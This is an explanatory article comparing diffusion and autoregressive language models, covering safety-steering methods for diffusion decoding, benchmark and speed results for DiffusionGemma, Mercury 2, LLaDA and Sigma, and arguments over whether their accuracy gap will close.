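The weight β grows as the draft comes to resemble the unsafe examples. If a token has a probability of 0.3 under the model and 0.8 under the unsafe examples, and β = 0.2, its new value is 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.2. In theory, the right β produces only safe text. Calculating it would require comparing the draft with nearly all the training data, so the method uses a rough substitute with a strength that developers tune by hand. It also applies the correction to the logarithms of the probabilities. Yusuf, Jiang and Park acknowledge that the result "is not a safety certificate". On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the method lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA.

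In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up method, SADDER, that corrects only the positions whose activations are closer to the average for harmful answers than to the average for safe ones. They compared it with several alternatives on the pre-trained LLaDA, generating 32 tokens per prompt. They used Llama Guard to judge safety and perplexity to measure fluency. Columns two and three show results for RealToxicityPrompts, and columns four and five for BeaverTails.

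| Method | Unsafe | Perplexity | Unsafe | Perplexity | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 38.6% | 21.1 | 38.6% | 20.6 | 32 |
| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 32.4% | 29.3 | 27.1% | 35.1 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 42.1 | 29.9% | 34.6 | 32 |
| Steering, then remasking | 22.4% | 225 | 15.6% | 487 | 55–62 |
| Best of 8 | 19.0% | 20.5 | 18.6% | 24.2 | 256 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 8 drafts | 20.6% | 21.3 | 28.2% | 22.7 | 256 |

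Correcting the probabilities needed no extra forward passes, but it removed only about a quarter of the unsafe texts and made the rest less fluent. The steer-and-remask method, which Yusuf and Shin's team adapted from work by Lee and Han, produced far fewer unsafe texts, but its output was often broken. Generating eight complete texts and keeping the safest gave safer and more fluent results than SADDER but took eight times as much computation. An autoregressive model can use this last method just as well.

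Uniform diffusion should suit this kind of correction, since every token stays open to change. On UDLM, a small uniform model, SADDER cut the unsafe share from 68.5% to 45.9%, while best-of-8 did not help. On Duo, also small and uniform, best-of-8 cut the unsafe share to 33.1%, compared with 43.6% for SADDER at its strongest setting. These models are much weaker than DiffusionGemma, which none of the four safeguard studies tested. The studies also didn't test a check that stops generation partway. Such a check would probably be the easiest to add, because it needs no method for repairing the draft, but it would have to correctly classify text that the model might still have changed.

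## Reasoning and coding results against autoregressive models

Autoregressive models still score higher than diffusion models of similar size on hard reasoning and programming problems. On easier problems the scores are close, and a diffusion model can generate text several times faster for a single user. The clearest evidence comes from DiffusionGemma, because its developers ran the same weights in both diffusion and autoregressive modes and compared the results with Gemma 4, the autoregressive model they started from.

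### One set of weights, two ways of generating

The table shows results from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, all with thinking mode on. The fourth column is the first minus the second, and the last is the second minus the third. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, with 30 problems a year. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard consists of difficult reasoning puzzles. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces use programming-contest problems. LiveCodeBench scores are the percentage solved, while Codeforces scores are ratings like those of chess players.

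| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive mode | DiffusionGemma, diffusion mode | Drop after retraining | Further drop with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1718 | 1569 | 1429 | 149 | 140 |
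| HumanEval | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.5 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

All three models solve nearly every GSM8K problem, so the benchmark barely separates them. The differences grow with difficulty. Gemma 4's Codeforces rating is 289 points higher, and under the usual rating formula a contestant with that lead would be expected to finish ahead about 84% of the time.

DiffusionGemma's diffusion mode trails Gemma 4 by about 8 points on average across the 18 text benchmarks scored out of 100. Retraining and diffusion decoding each account for about half of the gap. The average excludes an image benchmark on which a formatting fault lowered DiffusionGemma's score. The split varies a lot between tests, with diffusion decoding causing most of the drop on AIME and retraining causing most of it on LiveCodeBench. AIME is a small test, so the 15-point gap between the two modes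 amounts to four or five problems.

The autoregressive mode is an imperfect control. The last stage of training tuned the weights to produce good answers in a few denoising steps, which should favour the diffusion mode, but the autoregressive mode scored higher on 17 of the 18 text benchmarks. However, the weights came from an autoregressive model, and a network trained to denoise from the start might show a smaller difference.

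### Shorter reasoning as a possible explanation

Across seven benchmarks, Gemma 4 averaged 7,207 tokens per answer with thinking mode on, compared with 5,184 for DiffusionGemma's autoregressive mode and 4,001 for its diffusion mode. Reinforcement learning usually makes autoregressive models reason at greater length, which tends to raise their scores. DiffusionGemma's second training stage shortened its reasoning instead, and its developers list this brevity as a limitation.

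Length probably explains only part of the gap. With thinking mode off, Gemma 4 averaged 1,816 tokens and scored 80.0 on AIME, 72.6 on LiveCodeBench and 1529 on Codeforces. DiffusionGemma's diffusion mode with thinking on scored lower on all three, even though it used more than twice as many tokens. DiffusionGemma therefore seems to get less out of each token of reasoning.

Turning off thinking mode also changes how much of the loss comes from retraining and how much from decoding. On AIME, Gemma 4 then scored 80.0, DiffusionGemma's autoregressive mode 57.5 and its diffusion mode 50.8, so retraining accounts for 22.5 of the 29.2 points lost. On LiveCodeBench, the diffusion mode scored 60.6 and the autoregressive mode 58.3. The 15 points lost on AIME are therefore not a fixed effect of diffusion. A comparison at equal answer lengths would help, but the published scores do not include one.

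### Tool use

Tau2 is a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a model talks to a customer and calls other programs to look up or change records.

| Tau2 setting | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive mode | DiffusionGemma, diffusion mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 85.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Airline | 76.0% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| Telecom | 43.0% | 33.8% | 28.1% |

Diffusion mode trails Gemma 4 by 12 points on average, and retraining accounts for nearly 8 of them. One possible reason is the training mixture. The technical report lists helpfulness, mathematical reasoning, coding and instruction following as targets of the second stage, but not tool use. Tool-use tasks also take many turns, so one wrong early call can spoil the rest, and small losses in reliability add up. In the telecom setting, DiffusionGemma did slightly better without thinking mode (32.0%) than with it.

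### Speed for one user and for many

For a single request on one Nvidia H100 chip, DiffusionGemma averaged 1,479 tokens per second over seven benchmarks. Gemma 4 produced 204, or 303 with speculative decoding. The speed of a diffusion model depends on two quantities:

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{\text{tokens per forward pass}}{\text{seconds per forward pass}}$$

DiffusionGemma generates 19.74 tokens per pass and takes 13.56 milliseconds per pass, which gives 1,456 tokens per second. The table's 1,479 is an average of the speeds on each benchmark. Each pass computes 256 positions, compared with one for Gemma 4, but takes only 3.2 times as much GPU time because the additional positions mostly use computing capacity that would otherwise be idle.

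The additional time has three main sources. Different tokens in the canvas use different experts, so a pass loads about 84 experts per layer, compared with 8 for a single token. Attention takes about four times as long. The sampler also computes probabilities for 262,000 vocabulary tokens at all 256 positions, which takes 3.06 milliseconds instead of the 0.56 needed for one position.

DiffusionGemma's answers are also shorter, so the difference in waiting time is larger than the difference in speed. With thinking mode on, an average answer takes about 2.7 seconds from DiffusionGemma and 24 seconds from Gemma 4 with speculative decoding. Gemma 4 without thinking mode takes about 6 seconds and does better than DiffusionGemma on AIME, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, so DiffusionGemma's clearest advantage is for answers needed in under 6 seconds.

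Gemma 4's speculative decoding yielded only 1.4 tokens per forward pass in these measurements, while the best current methods yield 3 to 6. A better drafting model would narrow the gap. But even at 6 tokens per pass, with no extra time spent on drafting or checking, Gemma 4 would reach only 1,224 tokens per second.

The advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once. At about 32 or more simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 with speculative decoding produces more total tokens per second. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, give a rule of thumb that helps explain this. An H100 can do about 300 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to load one byte from memory. A model that computes b positions per request for B requests at once does roughly B × b operations per byte loaded, so the chip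 runs out of spare computing capacity when B × b reaches about 300.

For an autoregressive model, b is 1, and it takes hundreds of requests to fill the chip. DiffusionGemma's 256-token canvas gives b = 256, so a single request comes close. Beyond that point, each additional request adds computing time, and diffusion needs much more arithmetic per request. With 12 denoising steps and one pass to store the finished canvas, the network processes every output position 13 times, compared with once in ordinary autoregressive generation. The rule is rough, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, and DiffusionGemma's developers had not yet tuned their software for larger batches, so the crossover could move above 32. Even so, large services that already fill their chips have less to gain from diffusion than someone running a model alone.

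### Mercury 2 and LLaDA 2.1

Scores for other diffusion models range from much lower to much higher than DiffusionGemma's. Inception Labs has not disclosed the size of Mercury 2, its commercial model. LLaDA 2.1 Flash has 100 billion parameters, and the version of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion tested here has 14 billion. DiffusionGemma's developers ran these models themselves, with Mercury 2 at its high reasoning setting and LLaDA 2.1 in its speed-oriented "S Mode".

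| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash | Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 | 28.6 |
| Codeforces rating | 1718 | 1986 | 718 | – |
| HumanEval | 98.8 | 98.2 | 90.2 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.5 | 45.0 | – |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 600 | 375 | 49 |

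Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 on competition mathematics and contest programming, with answers about half as long. It is well behind on science questions, and it scored 48.9 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard against Gemma 4's 64.8. These results show that diffusion models can handle hard mathematics and programming, but not that diffusion is as good as autoregression at equal size, because Mercury 2 could be several times larger than Gemma 4 or have had much more training.

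Its speed is also uncertain. The developers could only time requests through a public interface, so they fitted a line to the results:

$$\text{total time} = \alpha \cdot \text{prompt tokens} + \beta \cdot \text{output tokens} + \gamma$$

Here γ is a fixed delay per request, and 1/β is the speed in tokens per second. The fit gave 600 for Mercury 2, while Inception Labs reports about 1,000 on newer Nvidia chips. Some of Mercury 2's answers got stuck in a reasoning loop and ran to the 50,000-token limit at very high speed, which inflated the fitted speed.

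LLaDA 2.1's GSM8K score is hard to believe. The model solves 80% of AIME problems but fails more than half of the easier GSM8K, and the older LLaDA2-flash solved 96.4% of GSM8K in Zhong and colleagues' tests. The low score more likely comes from the fast mode, or from how the answers were formatted or extracted, than from weak mathematical ability. Developers often tune rival models less carefully than their own, so the weak scores in this table deserve less trust than the strong ones.

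### Broader comparisons with models of similar size

Zhong's team published the broadest comparison in January 2026, testing eight masked diffusion models on 58 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, language understanding, tool use and coding. They used the same prompts and answer-matching rules throughout and gave each model its best default settings. Autoregressive models of comparable size were consistently more accurate. The study predates DiffusionGemma and its diffusion models are all masked, so it provides little evidence about models that use uniform noise.

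*Diffusion Language Models: An Experimental Analysis* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares several diffusion models with the autoregressive Qwen3. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. SDLM has 3 billion parameters, and the other diffusion models have 7 or 8 billion.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
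|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, autoregressive | 87.4 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, autoregressive | 81.2 | 72.0 | 62.6 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 83.4 | 69.5 | 49.0 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| Dream | 77.8 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| LLaDA | 65.4 | 33.5 | 40.6 |
| SDLM | 62.0 | 63.4 | 56.6 |

Fast-dLLM v2 beats Qwen3-8B on HumanEval, but so does the smaller Qwen3-4B, and by a wider margin. A 6-point difference on HumanEval is inconclusive because the test has only 164 problems and its scores are sensitive to answer format. The comparison also slightly favours diffusion, because each diffusion score is the best over several choices of step count and block length. Qwen3-8B leads all the diffusion models on the other two tests.

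Bertolani's team then varied those choices one at a time. When the models filled one token per step, changing the block length from 8 to 128 tokens had little effect on GSM8K and HumanEval. As the number of steps dropped below the number of tokens, the programming scores of LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 fell almost in proportion, while their GSM8K scores held up better until they filled more than about four tokens per step. This fits the explanation that accepting dependent tokens together hurts accuracy and that a long block does little harm in itself.

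They also counted the arithmetic operations needed to generate a complete GSM8K answer and found that Qwen3-8B used about 19 trillion, Fast-dLLM v2 about 33 trillion, and Dream nearly 24,000 trillion. Dream used about a thousand times as many operations as one of its forward passes requires, because it recomputed a full-length sequence at every step without a cache. Block diffusion avoids nearly all of this extra computation.

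*Diffusion Language Models for Mobile Edge Agentic AI* (2026), a more favourable review, concludes that diffusion models have begun to approach autoregressive ones on general reasoning and code. Its evidence is largely comparisons of LLaDA 8B with Llama 3 8B, and of Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3. Such comparisons look different after instruction tuning. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, but Mardani's team lists the instruction-tuned Dream at 81.0% on GSM8K, 43.0% on the harder MATH-500 problems and 55.5% on HumanEval. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B reached 91.9%, 75.1% and 77.4%. Dream was therefore much weaker than its autoregressive relative as an assistant, the form in which most people would use it.

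### Uniform diffusion ahead on school mathematics

A controlled experiment with smaller models produced a different ranking. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 2.1 trillion tokens each. One was autoregressive, one used masked diffusion, and one, Duo, used uniform diffusion. The fourth, Eso-LM, is a masked model that applies causal attention to tokens in a shuffled order so that it can use a cache.

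They then ran multiple-choice tests, including ARC-Easy (school science) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). Next, they fine-tuned every model on 385,000 school mathematics problems, searching for the best learning rate for each, and tested them on GSM8K. The last column comes from a separate series of smaller models and shows how much more training computation each method needed to predict text as well as an autoregressive model.

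| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Easy | PIQA | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 62.9% | 72.7% | 78.1% | 1× |
| Uniform diffusion (Duo) | 65.8% | 53.4% | 62.7% | 23× |
| Masked diffusion | 58.8% | 50.5% | 62.2% | 14× |
| Eso-LM | 33.4% | 46.0% | 55.6% | 32× |

Uniform diffusion scored highest on GSM8K although it was much worse than autoregression at predicting text. Sahoo's team concludes that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is useful for comparing models of one kind but can mislead when comparing different kinds. This warning is sound and applies to the many papers that rank diffusion methods by perplexity alone.

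The lead is small, about 38 of 1,319 problems. If the two models' errors were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Autoregression has a far larger lead over uniform diffusion on the two multiple-choice tests in the table, at 15 to 19 points.

All four models generated their GSM8K answers from left to right, one token at a time, at about 25 tokens per second, so the experiment also did not test parallel or free-order generation. Sahoo's team chose this setup because confidence-based sampling had effectively become left-to-right in earlier work. Any benefit for uniform diffusion must therefore come from its training, perhaps because the network learned to judge visible tokens that might be wrong.

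In a separate speed test, they generated unprompted text with the smaller models and had Llama 2 score its quality. Autoregressive models wrote the best text but could not exceed about 200 tokens per second. Above that speed, uniform diffusion or Eso-LM wrote the best text.

### Sigma at 3 and 8 billion parameters

Nvidia's Sigma models, which use continuous diffusion, come closest to matching autoregressive models of the same size. Mardani's team tested the pre-trained versions on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the instruction-tuned versions on ten that also covered competition mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and instruction following. The table shows average scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

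| Model | Pre-trained, six benchmarks | Instruction-tuned, ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, autoregressive | 68.9 | 62.8 |
| The autoregressive model that Sigma started from | 69.8 | – |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 8B, autoregressive mode | 69.7 | 63.6 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 8B, diffusion mode | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Sigma 8B, autoregressive mode | 67.5 | 58.7 |
| Sigma 8B, diffusion mode | 71.2 | 59.1 |

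Before instruction tuning, Sigma's diffusion mode has the highest average and beats Sigma's own autoregressive mode by almost 4 points, the reverse of the DiffusionGemma result. Part of that margin exists because Sigma's training left its autoregressive mode 2.3 points below the model it started from. The diffusion mode scores 1.4 points above that starting model, after training on more than 300 billion additional tokens.

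Sigma's lead required a lot of computation, with 256 denoising steps for every block of 32 tokens. With 32 steps per block, or one forward pass per token, its average was 70.2, still slightly above the starting model. A distilled version with 8 steps per block matched the slow sampler on GSM8K and HumanEval. The team chose the sampler's guidance settings partly by accuracy on the same benchmarks, which gives Sigma an advantage over models that needed no such settings, so a lead of a point or two should count as a tie.

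After instruction tuning, Sigma falls behind. Its diffusion mode averages 59.1, compared with 62.8 for Qwen3-8B and 63.6 for Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion in its autoregressive mode. The largest differences are in competition mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, Sigma solved 17.0% of the problems, compared with 22.1% for Qwen3-8B and 33.3% for Nemotron's autoregressive mode. The differences are smaller at 3 billion parameters, where Sigma's diffusion mode averages 53.3 and the slightly larger Qwen3-4B averages 53.2.

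This pattern resembles DiffusionGemma's, where diffusion and autoregressive models perform similarly on school mathematics and short programs but not on problems that need long reasoning. Post-training may be part of the cause, since Mardani's team used only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning, which drives much of the recent progress in long reasoning, to future work.

### The case for a lasting gap

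One argument is that diffusion models make errors when they predict tokens in parallel, because they predict each token independently of the others. Filling fewer tokens at a time can avoid these errors, but it makes the models slower and more like autoregressive models. DiffusionGemma has the same tradeoff, because its training made it faster but less accurate on hard problems.

The results on training computation are similar. Wang and colleagues revisited the estimate that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation to train as autoregression, using about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. They found a factor of 17.8 for whole-sequence masked diffusion, scored with the usual bound on the likelihood. They then changed the method in three ways.

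First, they replaced the bound with an exact likelihood. At each step, the procedure finds the open position where the network is most confident, whatever token it predicts, records the probability the network gives to the true token there, and reveals that token. Because the order depends only on tokens already revealed, the product of these probabilities is a proper likelihood for the sampler people use in practice. This lowered the factor to 12.8 with no change to the models, so over a quarter of the original gap came from the measurement.

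Second, they trained the models in blocks. Third, they split the network into an encoder for finished text and a decoder for the noisy block, which saves computation because the finished text doesn't pass through the whole network again.

| Block length | Block diffusion, one network | Block diffusion, encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.6× | 7.8× |
| 16 | 7.8× | 6.3× |
| 8 | 5.9× | 4.6× |
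| 4 | 4.1× | 3.0× |

Wang's team concludes that training diffusion models from scratch is far more practical than people had assumed. Their results support this, but they also fit the argument that the gap with autoregressive models will last. A diffusion model with one-token blocks is an autoregressive model, so the extra computation diffusion needs has to shrink as blocks get shorter. At 32 tokens, the block length that Sigma and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion use, diffusion still needs nearly eight times as much computation as an autoregressive model.

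The gap also showed no sign of closing with scale. The fitted curves for the two kinds of model are almost parallel, and a test with three times the largest budget in the fit reproduced the difference in loss almost exactly. But pre-training iLLaDA took about 5,000 times as much computation as the largest budget Wang's team used to fit its curves, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. It is uncertain whether the curves hold at that scale.

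### The case for a passing gap

Much of DiffusionGemma's deficit against autoregressive models may come from how little it was trained. Its developers skipped diffusion pre-training, kept fine-tuning short because their computing budget was limited, and designed the last stage to make the model fast. They also reused the architecture and data mixture of an autoregressive model. During fine-tuning, scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training time, most steeply in thinking mode. If that trend continued, each further doubling of training time would add about the same number of points. The developers did not test this, and such trends usually flatten eventually.

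Better methods have also produced large gains. Those in Wang's study came from ideas published within about two years, and most large diffusion models still don't use the encoder–decoder design. Sigma shows that continuous diffusion can match autoregressive models before instruction tuning. Mercury 2, whatever its size, is a diffusion model that beats Gemma 4 on some of the hardest tests.

Diffusion may also have an advantage when training data is limited. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which models were trained repeatedly on the same text, and masked diffusion models eventually outperformed autoregressive ones. This is likely because masked training hides different tokens on each pass, so the model has new predictions to make even when the text repeats. For developers who run short of good text, this could matter more than the amount of computing required.

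These arguments make it plausible that the accuracy gap will narrow, and the strongest evidence is Sigma's result at equal size. To show that the gap has closed, a diffusion model would have to match an autoregressive model's accuracy after reinforcement learning, on problems that need long reasoning, while still filling many tokens per pass. None of the diffusion models compared here does all of this against an autoregressive model of known, equal size. The comparisons also leave out the strongest systems of late 2026. Zhong's team included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, in its comparison, and the other studies used autoregressive models of at most a few tens of billions of parameters.

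### Using diffusion to speed up an autoregressive model

Developers can also combine the two methods and avoid the accuracy gap. Sigma has both modes in the same network, so it can do speculative decoding without a separate drafting model. One diffusion pass drafts 32 tokens, and one autoregressive pass checks them and adds a token of its own. If the check accepts A tokens on average, the model gains

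$$\frac{A+1}{2} \text{ tokens per forward pass}$$

Accepting nine tokens, for example, yields five tokens per pass. The final text is identical to what the autoregressive mode would produce alone. In tests on one request at a time, the 8-billion-parameter Sigma averaged 3.46 times the speed of its own autoregressive mode, and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion averaged 3.04 times.

The accuracy then matches that of the autoregressive mode, which for Sigma is somewhat less accurate than the model it started from. The speed-up is also smaller than DiffusionGemma's sevenfold advantage over Gemma 4 without speculative decoding. DiffusionGemma's developers suggest combining the modes differently, by sending urgent or easy requests to the diffusion mode and hard ones to the autoregressive mode of the same weights. By their figures, this would lose almost no accuracy on school mathematics and recover most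 of the accuracy lost on AIME.
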